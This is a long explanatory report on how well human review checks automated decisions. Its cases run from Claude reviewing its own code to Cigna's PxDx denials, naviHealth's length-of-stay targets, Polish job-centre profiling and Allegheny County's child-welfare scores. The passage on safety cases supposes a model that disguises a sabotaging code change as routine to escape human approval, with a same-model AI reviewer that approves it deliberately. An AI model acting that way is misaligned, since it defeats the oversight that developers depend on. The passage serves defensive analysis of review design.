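Paddo admires most of Anthropic's process but objects that every AI reviewer in it is Claude, which also wrote the code. Five reviewers that each catch 60 per cent of bugs would together catch about 99 per cent if they worked independently, but only 60 per cent if they all had the same blind spots, in which case four of them would add only cost. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, and copies of one model are likely to be closer to 60 per cent.

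To test this, paddo searched five weeks of his own logs for changes that a different company's model had reviewed after Claude. In 45 of the 51 reviews, the second model found at least one bug that Claude checked and accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug would have let a user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

These numbers are rough, as paddo says. A single pull request supplied 12 of the 29 reviews with serious bugs, and some of the code had changed between the two reviews, so Claude hadn't missed every bug on the list. He had run his Claude reviews at only a medium effort setting. A fair comparison would have included a second careful review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. But he also found that models repeat their own mistakes. On one change, an Anthropic model failed the same two tests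 in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time.

The Claude Code team's process has some protection against this because parts of it don't rely on Claude's judgement. Automated tests either pass or fail, people approve the riskiest changes, and staff use each version before customers do. But Claude may have written some of the tests as well as the code, so both could contain the same misunderstanding of what the code should do. Adding a reviewer from another company would be a cheap improvement, provided somebody checks its false alarms.

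### What people stop learning

Reviewers also learn from the code they read. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) recalls that teams used to learn how their system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. He later co-wrote the Claude Code team's account, which lists shared understanding as one of the two purposes of review.

Rules that remove the easy changes from people's queues could weaken this understanding, because reviewers would still have to judge the difficult changes but would no longer see the routine ones that teach them how the system normally behaves. Genuine review requires competence, which could decline over a year or two while every number the company tracks stays steady. Staff can already be far removed from the work. According to the interview published by O'Reilly, an Anthropic employee named Cat learned that somebody had fixed a problem assigned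 to her only when her Claude found that a colleague's Claude had merged the fix.

The Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, according to InfoQ. That was surely true of most large systems before AI, and engineers managed by knowing their own part well. PyTorch's playbook suggests that people can understand a design well by asking an AI system factual questions about it, even if they haven't read every line. The playbook also describes a plan to let the owner of each part of the code comment before others change it, which would keep at least one person informed.

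The PyTorch developer ezyang (2026), in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, sees review between teammates as a way for people to align their views over time, which an AI summary can't replace. Adams and colleagues say they analysed how RADAR affects the spread of knowledge at Meta and found the trade-off favourable for now, because the changes it handles differ from those people usually review. They don't report the results of that analysis, and warn that the balance may shift as RADAR covers more code.

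### Safety cases that rely on human oversight

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An AI laboratory might argue in one that its model could not do serious damage inside the company because people oversee its work. If the model writes most of the laboratory's code, the rules for code review become part of the evidence for that claim. The argument is much stronger if a person reviews every change that could disable the laboratory's monitoring than if a person merely has the option to review any change.

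Reverts and incidents are also the wrong evidence for this purpose, because they mostly record accidental faults that somebody noticed. A safety case may have to consider a model that deliberately hides a harmful change. Such a model would have reason to make the change look routine, so that a risk score based on past accidents would exempt it from human approval. If the AI reviewer is a copy of the same model, it might miss the change or deliberately approve it.

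Rules that always require a person to review certain code help more here than a general risk score. Anthropic has such a rule for the files that control its automated tests, and a laboratory could extend the same protection to its monitoring and access controls. It would still have to measure whether reviewers notice sabotage, because even two approvals on a risky change give little protection if neither reviewer can recognise what is wrong with it. It could do this by planting harmless imitations of sabotage, as airports do with images of weapons.

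## Health insurers and the reviewers who signed off algorithmic denials

Anthropic and Meta can decide which code changes skip human review, but US health insurers have less freedom. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so an insurer that automates refusals still needs a doctor's signature. At Cigna, doctors reportedly signed refusals in bulk without opening patients' files. At naviHealth, part of UnitedHealth Group, managers reportedly set staff a target for keeping patients' nursing-home stays close to the length a computer had predicted. Both companies dispute important parts of these accounts.

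### How PxDx matched claims to a list

Cigna calls its claim-review system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated it in 2023, using internal company records and interviews with former staff. They reported that Cigna listed the tests and treatments it would accept for particular illnesses, and software compared each claim with the list. If the procedure matched the diagnosis, Cigna could pay automatically. If it didn't, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

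Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test in 2021 because of persistent bone pain, and it showed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by a medical director that said the test was not medically necessary. His file recorded the pain and the result, but former employees said that medical directors saw no patient records and signed refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

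Alan Muney, whose team built the system, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. An ordinary refusal, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars. Signing refusals in bulk made it worthwhile to refuse much smaller claims. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve damage test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim, and it went ahead.

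Before PxDx, Cigna paid claims for the nerve test without looking at them, so the system didn't replace careful review. With PxDx, Cigna often refused these claims, still without looking at them. This is worse for patients, who get a bill when an insurer refuses a claim by mistake but lose nothing when it pays one by mistake.

### An average of 1.2 seconds

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents ProPublica saw. That comes to about 100 hours in total. ProPublica doesn't explain how the average was calculated, but the obvious method would be to divide the time doctors spent signing batches by the number of claims in them. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once may not look at any of the claims, so an average calculated this way doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each one for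 1.2 seconds.

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Even without the average, the number of refusals suggests that claims got little review. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Someone who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had 9.5 seconds per claim, which is not enough time to read a medical file. Two colleagues refused more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 claims in two months, so three people apparently accounted for most of the total.

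The scorecards show that Cigna tracked its doctors' output. ProPublica does not report a minimum number of refusals, or any reward or penalty tied to the figures, so the evidence does not establish that Cigna had a throughput target.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that nobody was denied care, because the reviews take place after treatment. Cigna has also described PxDx as a simple sorting tool, not AI. The published description supports this, since looking up a pair of codes in a list requires no machine learning, although Rogin presented the system as artificial intelligence on PBS News Hour. The distinction matters little for human review, because a doctor who doesn't open the file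 can't correct the errors of either kind of system.

The explanation about faster payment doesn't fit the nerve test, because Cigna was already paying for the test in every case. The explanation may well be true of other procedures. The number of claims the system approves is unknown.

The main reason for having a doctor read each patient's file is that a list of which tests suit which illnesses can't allow for a patient whose symptoms justify an unusual test. A better argument for signing in bulk is that if experts have drawn up the list carefully, another doctor may add little by repeating their judgement for every claim. Meta treats some of its scripts this way, with people approving the script instead of each edit it makes. But Meta doesn't then record a human review of every edit, whereas Cigna sent van Terheyden a letter with a doctor's signature.

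Patients have since sued Cigna over PxDx. The figures above come from reporters' documents and interviews, not from a court's findings.

### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people, and private insurers run an alternative called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth manages the care of patients who have left hospital but may not be ready to go home.

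naviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long such a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The tool finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and produces an estimate, such as 16.6 days.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' combined stays within 3 per cent of the days that the tool predicted. The target was tightened to 1 per cent in 2023, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for a total of 101.

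This left little room for exceptions. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their predicted stays would total 459 days, and 1 per cent of that is about four and a half days. A single patient who caught pneumonia and needed another week would exceed that allowance. At 3 per cent, the allowance would have been almost 14 days.

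Even a case manager with perfect judgement would miss the target in some years. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but the stays patients need vary around them with a standard deviation of seven days. A case manager with 27 patients at a time and stays of 17 days would see about 580 patients a year. If everyone stayed exactly as long as they needed to, the year's total would exceed the 3 per cent limit by chance about one year in 25, and the 1 per cent limit more than one year in four. To be sure of meeting the 1 per cent limit, the case manager would have to get some patients out before they were ready to leave.

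The change from 3 to 1 per cent may exaggerate how much naviHealth tightened the rule. The 2023 target included "short stays", in which patients chose to recover at home or soon went back to hospital, while the 2022 document doesn't mention them. The unused days from these stays would make the target easier for a case manager to meet, even if the stay was short because the patient returned to hospital on day 5 of a predicted 17.

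### Why a target for agreement differs from a target for speed

A speed target harms review by taking away time, and an employer can repair much of the damage with better tools or fewer cases. Neither helps when the target is for agreement with the algorithm. Suppose nH Predict estimates that a patient needs 17 days, and a case manager who reads the notes closely realises that she needs 24. A speed target penalises the case manager for the time spent reading, but not for the correction. Under the length-of-stay target, the correction itself adds seven days to the case manager's total. Someone with more skill and more time would find more patients like her, and so get a worse score.

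The loan officer who had to clear 60 files a day had time for only three reversals, but her employer could fix that by shortening the paperwork. Shorter paperwork would not have fixed the problem at naviHealth, because managers there counted the extra days of care.

A target like this also makes evidence of the tool's accuracy unreliable. If staff work to make stays match predictions, comparing predicted and actual stays will make the tool look accurate even when patients are leaving too early. If naviHealth added those stays to its database, future predictions would be based partly on decisions that earlier predictions influenced.

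UnitedHealth had reasons to want shorter stays. Nursing homes have long profited from keeping patients as long as possible, most people would rather recover at home, and leaving sooner lowers the risk of infection. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the tool was helpful and that the problem was how managers used it. It is also reasonable to question a case manager whose patients regularly stay much longer than similar people elsewhere, but someone then has to check whether those patients needed the extra days, which can't be determined from the percentage.

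Former staff said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for failing to meet goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her case doesn't show that someone could be fired for missing the target alone.

### The reply that the tool is only a guide

UnitedHealth says naviHealth uses the tool to guide care planning, not to decide coverage. A naviHealth spokesperson didn't deny that the 1 per cent target existed, but said it was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said that if case managers missed the target, supervisors would look into possible reasons but wouldn't apply it to an individual patient's care.

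UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, can approve care but cannot refuse it. According to the filing, only medical directors, who are physicians, can refuse care, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company also agreed to produce documents showing that these doctors' pay does not depend on how many requests they refuse.

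The target could still affect who gets care even if all of this is true. naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors. The coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a doctor. If approving more days hurts the coordinator's own figures, the coordinator has a reason to refer the case instead, and a doctor with a long queue may then refuse. The doctor would sign the refusal, but the coordinator would be the one under pressure to agree with the prediction.

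UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care, although it says they schedule reviews using their own clinical judgement. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth directed staff to time reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date predicted. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a suspicious coincidence in which insurers often stopped paying on the day the tool had predicted. The timing of reviews might explain this. Payment is most likely to stop when somebody reviews the case, so the coincidence doesn't prove that the tool made the decision.

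Some evidence suggests that doctors also relied on the tool. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, a naviHealth medical director cited a prediction of 16.6 days in arguing that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for care. Her insurer, a different company, stopped paying on the 17th day. In 2021, staff complained that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations for more care, and a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was not aware of such complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document. These incidents are not enough to establish how more than a hundred doctors usually work.

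### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They want to make the case a class action for everyone the company denied benefits because of nH Predict. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth followed its own insurance documents, which state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions.

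The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the performance, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. The court rejected the company's argument that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators don't refuse care. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how the nH Predict tool works and on its internal AI review board, but not the source code or underlying data. The order leaves open whether nH Predict determines coverage.

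Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, says the lawsuit "has no merit", according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The case is moving slowly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. In August UnitedHealth asked to amend its answer to the lawsuit, and the plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that it had waited too long to raise a new defence. Almost three years after the STAT reports, there is good evidence that the target existed, but it is still an allegation that UnitedHealth let the tool replace its doctors.

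### Refusals before and after naviHealth

The best figures on refusals come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, based on more than 280,000 pages of company documents. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, refused 8.7 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while its overall refusal rate hardly changed. The rise was steepest for nursing homes, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests.

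| Share of requests refused | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, nursing homes | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospitals | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, nursing homes | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, nursing homes | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

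These are refusals to admit patients, whereas the length-of-stay target concerned patients already in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that nH Predict did not make decisions about admission. In its 2026 court filing, the company says that care coordinators have not used the tool for any part of those decisions since May 2023, which suggests they used it for some part before then.

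The comparisons in the table make it unlikely that the tool explains the whole increase. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, yet refusals rose sharply for both. Humana also had a contract with naviHealth, but its refusal rate for nursing homes fell slightly. CVS refused a larger share of nursing-home requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year. A broader effort at UnitedHealthcare to cut spending on this kind of care would fit the figures better. The Subcommittee's staff found the pattern troubling whether software or people had caused it. They took the performance targets from STAT's reporting and did not confirm them independently.

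More refusals don't necessarily mean more mistakes. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Cases took less time, and staff refused more of them. According to the minutes of a company meeting, refusals rose because of evidence against approval that earlier reviewers had missed. That is possible, but confirming it would require an independent check of the refused cases.

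After further reports from the health department's Inspector General, two senators on the Subcommittee demanded more records from all three insurers, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

### What appeals can and cannot show

Critics of insurers often cite the share of appeals that succeed. In 2022, Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.4 million requests in full or in part. Patients appealed fewer than 10 per cent of these refusals, and the insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of those appealed.

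The 80 per cent figure covers only refusals that patients appealed, so it can't be applied to all refusals. If patients appeal ten of 100 refusals and win eight, and every appeal is decided correctly, then at least eight refusals were wrong and at least two were right. The other 90 are unknown, so the number of wrong refusals could be anything from eight to 98.

A sample that doesn't depend on who complains is far more informative. The Inspector General's staff sampled requests that insurers had refused in 2019 and found that the insurers should have approved 13 per cent of them. If that rate also applied to the 100 refusals above, 13 would be wrong, and appeals would have corrected at most eight of them.

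People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. They may have stronger cases, larger bills, or a relative with time to help. Holly Hennessy told Ross and Herman that she made about 100 phone calls when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the care of her mother, Dolores Millam, who had broken a leg. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first reviewer was careless, since a hospital may send records that were missing the first time. The Subcommittee's report suggests that insurers may also grant appeals because losing before the independent reviewer could lower their public quality ratings.

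Some appeals fail even though the refusal was wrong. Millam lost two appeals before a judge ruled that her insurer should pay in full. Van Terheyden's first appeal failed because he had no earlier record of vitamin D deficiency, which he was unlikely to have without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, even if every appeal succeeded, about 17,000 of the 17,800 yearly refusals for the nerve test would stand. Rogin reports that insurers' customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of more than 49 million refusals in 2021.

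A former case manager said that naviHealth almost always refused coverage again soon after a patient won an appeal. The company replied that a patient's circumstances may have changed, or that it may disagree with the outside reviewer. Because one patient can have several appeals, the number of appeals is not the number of people affected.

Appeals become even less informative when managers try to reduce them. Lynch said a supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often. naviHealth says it asks patients why they appeal so that it can improve its service. In December 2022, a group at UnitedHealthcare discussed using machine learning to identify cases that patients were likely to appeal. The stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. But if an insurer took more care only with those cases, fewer of its denials would be overturned, and it would still deny other patients as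 often as before.

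## Public caseworkers who could overrule a score

naviHealth's target penalised case managers for departing from a prediction. Some public offices have no known target of that kind, and their rules let staff overrule a computer's score. Job-centre counsellors in Poland hardly ever used this power. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used it often, and more often when the score was wrong. Immigration officials at the UK Home Office can also reject what their software recommends, but agreeing reportedly takes them less work.

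### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

In May 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". It used 24 pieces of information about each person and scored each piece from 0 to 8. Eight pieces, such as age and length of unemployment, came from existing records. A counsellor at the job centre collected the other 16 in an interview, choosing answers from a fixed list that the unemployed person did not see.

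The profile determined what help someone could apply for. The government's explanatory note to a later bill, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, lists the options. People in profile I, classed as independent and active, mostly got job offers, with training or money to start a business in justified cases. Those in profile II could use almost everything the job centre had. Those in profile III, classed as furthest from finding work, could get little more than special programmes, supported employment or a place in a social cooperative.

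Job centres hardly ever ran the special programmes meant for profile III, which left most people in this profile with no support, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. About 33 per cent of unemployed people were in profile III, 65 per cent in profile II and 2 per cent in profile I, according to *Profiling the unemployed*, a 2018 article from the Berlin research institute HIIG.

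Unemployed people could not appeal separately against their profile. If they refused profiling, they lost their registration as unemployed, for 120 days the first time and 270 days by the third. Their main protection against a wrong profile was therefore the counsellor, who formally made the final decision.

### What it took to change a profile

A counsellor who agreed with the software's profile only had to accept it, but one who disagreed had to type a justification and saw a warning that the program recorded all changes. The ministry could then check those changes.

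Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. Tarkowski's *Poland* also cites official data that put the share below 1 per cent. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's later paper, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), puts it below 4 per cent. Most counsellors probably knew they could change a profile, because 49.3 per cent had done so at least once.

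Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the low figure partly to the time it took to write a justification and the prospect of ministry scrutiny. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. If a justification takes four minutes to write, disagreeing with the software would at least double the length of one of those interviews.

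The ministry had a reasonable argument for making profiles difficult to change. Critics of the previous system said that it let staff make arbitrary decisions and that access to help varied from place to place. Letting counsellors change any profile without giving a reason might have brought those problems back. But the software recorded reasons only for disagreement, so the ministry had no reasons to review when a counsellor accepted every profile without thinking.

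The training materials also said that counsellors could change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between an unemployed person's attitude and answers. This would help catch people gaming the questionnaire, but it would do little for someone who answered honestly but whom the formula put in the wrong group.

### Disagreement that the software did not record

Counsellors could also influence the result before the software calculated it. One question was about what made it difficult for the person to take a job, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor told researchers she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-search skills if the problem was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III regardless of the automatic score.

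According to HIIG, many clerks treated the computer's profile as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. A counsellor who changes the answers until the software produces the profile she has in mind has overruled it, but the official rate would count this as agreement. The 0.58 per cent rate therefore understates how much people influenced the profiles. This influence was not necessarily careful review, since counsellors who chose an answer in 20 seconds were often guessing. Having to justify open disagreement may have encouraged counsellors to change the answers instead.

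### How the Polish scheme ended

Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, investigated the scheme using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It called for a right of appeal. Its campaign persuaded Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to take the matter to court, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019).

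The Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018) struck down the provision that had left the profiling rules to a ministerial regulation, because the constitution requires an act of parliament for rules on collecting personal data. That reason had little to do with counsellors' behaviour. The Tribunal gave the government 12 months before the provision lapsed. It unanimously found the lack of a separate appeal constitutional.

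The government decided to abolish profiling in June 2019 instead of putting the rules into an act of parliament. Its explanatory note also cites a 2016 survey of 327 job centres, in which 44.6 per cent said profiling did not help them direct support better and 21.4 per cent found it hard to say. The note gives these as shares of offices, although GISWatch describes a similar figure as a share of staff. Many of the complaints were about the fixed list of help for each profile, so they don't show how often people were given the wrong profile.

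### Explaining only a rejection

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies rules to migrants' records and recommends what immigration enforcement staff should consider next. Officials reportedly have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Privacy International, a campaign group, adds that officials have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. This leaves them less time to correct the mistake if they accept a bad recommendation in a hurry.

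Privacy International asks what would stop officials with demanding targets and a backlog from rubber-stamping the tool's recommendations. The question is fair, but there seem to be no public figures on how often officials accept them, so the evidence of a problem comes from the tool's design rather than from officials' decisions.

Extra work probably discourages officials more when they are unsure of an error than when it is obvious. An official who sees that a recommendation concerns the wrong person will reject it even if that means writing a paragraph, but one who is only 60 per cent sure that something is wrong may let it through, especially late in the day. A rule like this could therefore lead officials to miss errors in doubtful cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

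Asking officials to explain why they rejected a recommendation also has benefits. The explanations can help developers find where their rules fail, and having to give a reason discourages officials from rejecting recommendations out of prejudice or habit. An office could keep these benefits by asking for a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation, though busy staff would soon start pasting in the same sentence. Officials could instead record their own choice before they see the recommendation. Agreeing would then take no less effort than disagreeing, but each case would take longer.

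The Home Office makes the tool sound less consequential. In a freedom-of-information case, it told the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, that the wider programme saves staff from searching for the next record, leaving them more time for casework. If officials then examine each case properly, a poor recommendation may waste only a few minutes of their time. But they may never get to a case that the tool ranks too low, and a person it wrongly puts forward may face enforcement action sooner.

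On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in the electronic monitoring of migrants. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), the group alleges that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. The 94-page submission could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tools, according to Computer Weekly. The ICO does not seem to have published a decision.

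### One override rate, three different offices

An override rate doesn't show how many scores were wrong, so Poland's 0.58 per cent doesn't prove that counsellors failed to check them. The table shows three imaginary offices that each handle 10,000 cases and change 58 scores. In these examples, changing a wrong score always corrects it.

| | Good tool, alert staff | Poor tool, passive staff | Poor tool, haphazard staff |
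|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong scores that staff changed | 55 | 58 | 6 |
| Right scores that staff changed | 3 | 0 | 52 |
| Override rate | 0.58% | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| Catch rate | 92% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Wrong results after review | 8 | 942 | 1,046 |

Review removes almost all the errors in the first office but very few in the second. The haphazard staff leave more wrong results than there would have been without review.

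The override rate equals e × d + (1 − e) × f, where e is again the error rate, d is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct scores that staff change by mistake. A manager who knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. To estimate them, the manager needs a second review of a random sample of cases by staff who don't see the scores.

Even a rough estimate of e makes the override rate more useful. If Polish counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles and caught at least half of the wrong ones, no more than 1.16 per cent of profiles can have been wrong. That would be remarkably accurate for a five-minute interview. Poland's audit office also found that unemployed people in most of the job centres it inspected had trouble understanding some questions, which could have led to unsuitable profiles. Counsellors therefore probably missed most of the wrong profiles, unless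 they had already corrected many of them by adjusting the answers.

Even a careful second reviewer in Poland would have had to decide what counted as a wrong profile. The ministry had adjusted the formula to put a chosen share of people in each group and had not tested whether the groups differed in their chances of finding work, so two experienced counsellors could reasonably have disagreed about the same person.

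A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Staff may be catching many errors, or they may have stopped paying attention to a useful tool after seeing it make a few mistakes, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Comparing d with f helps tell these apart, because staff who can recognise errors will change a larger share of the wrong scores than of the right ones, whereas staff who change scores at random will change both equally often.

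### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

Researchers can rarely compare how staff in a real office handle correct and wrong scores, because nobody knows at the time which scores are wrong. A technical fault made this comparison possible in Allegheny County by causing its child-welfare tool to display wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what staff did when this happened.

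When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has helped by searching official records and giving each case a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the predicted risk that a child will later be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation. The call worker can still decide against investigating, but only with a supervisor's approval.

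The fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool could, for example, miss part of a family's history with child welfare. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been and compared both versions with the staff's decisions. They excluded cases where the law required an investigation, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

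Staff paid attention to the tool when choosing which cases to investigate. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after it arrived, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could. But among cases that a correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Staff also overruled mandatory labels more often when the labels were wrong. They overruled 34 per cent of all the mandatory labels they saw, and 43 per cent of those that appeared only because of the fault. The 34 per cent includes the faulty labels, so the gap between the overrule rates for correct and faulty labels was larger than nine percentage points. If a quarter of the labels were faulty, for example, staff would have overruled about 31 per cent of the correct ones.

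The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the rest. A social worker then visited each family under investigation and decided whether to open a case. Social workers opened one for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and for 15 per cent of the others in the same range. The call workers were evidently responding to signs of real need.

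Staff still investigated 57 per cent of the cases with a faulty mandatory label, and an unnecessary investigation burdens a family. Below the highest scores, they were not much better at recognising when a score was too high. The supervisor rule can't explain this, because it applied only to cases labelled mandatory. Call workers may simply worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary visit. The bias can be the opposite in another setting. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Maryland study in which judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

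The study also measures errors against the tool's own corrected score, which is only a prediction. A call worker who overruled a correctly calculated score might have had a good reason that wasn't in the records, such as something the caller said. The study doesn't suggest that staff realised the tool was broken. They may have formed their own view from the call and the records, and that view happened to fit the correct score better than the displayed one. This protected many of the children concerned, but it didn't alert anyone to the fault.

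### What helped staff disagree

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result, based partly on discussions with county staff. Call workers heard the original report, and they had the time and access to look up the same records that the tool used, including the correct versions of the facts it got wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and they ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If not, an office's check on the tool could work well for several years and gradually weaken as experienced staff leave.

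Showing staff only a number may also have helped. If the tool had listed the facts behind each score, staff might have noticed the zeros and reported the fault. But they might equally have trusted the list, stopped opening the original records, and missed the errors.

Polish counsellors had some of the same advantages. They met the person and entered most of the answers themselves, so they often knew things that the formula left out. They mainly lacked time. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues has found that time pressure can make people rely too heavily on a decision tool.

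Both systems made some disagreement with the score harder, yet Allegheny's staff still overruled a third of the mandatory labels. A call worker there had to convince a supervisor who could discuss the case, while a Polish counsellor had to leave a written record for a distant ministry. Allegheny's staff also needed approval to leave a high-scoring child without an investigation, but not to investigate a low-scoring one. That difference makes sense if missing a child in danger is the worse mistake. Poland's rule had no such justification, because it took as much work to give someone more help as to give them less.

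Later research also links frontline oversight to working conditions. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish scheme, groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It presents these as adding to earlier research, which had concentrated on the mental habits that lead people to rely too much on machines. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), based on fieldwork at an agency in Wisconsin, describes staff using algorithms under pressure from legislation and their own organisation. Training on automation bias would not relieve that pressure or the shortage of time in Polish job centres.

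The Wisconsin study also summarises research in which Allegheny's staff reduced racial bias by overruling wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found little change in racial disparities after the county adopted the tool. Both findings can be true, because a tool that would widen a gap if staff always followed its scores may leave the gap unchanged when they overrule some of them.

None of these studies shows whether children were safer as a result. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, did measure harm. Hospital admissions linked to child injuries fell by 21 per cent when staff had an algorithm's support. This is good evidence that people with a score can do better than people without one. However, the experiment did not include staff who had to follow the score, so it cannot show how much of the benefit depends on the power to overrule it.

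## Patent examiners and the time allowed per application

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) sets how many hours an examiner should spend on an application, and reduces the number with each promotion. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, compared the same examiners' decisions before and after these cuts. Nobody could make a similar comparison for the Polish counsellors, who had very little time for each interview. The paper's data end in 2012, before the office had its current AI tools, so the study isolates the effect of the time limit on expert review.

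### The examiner's task and target

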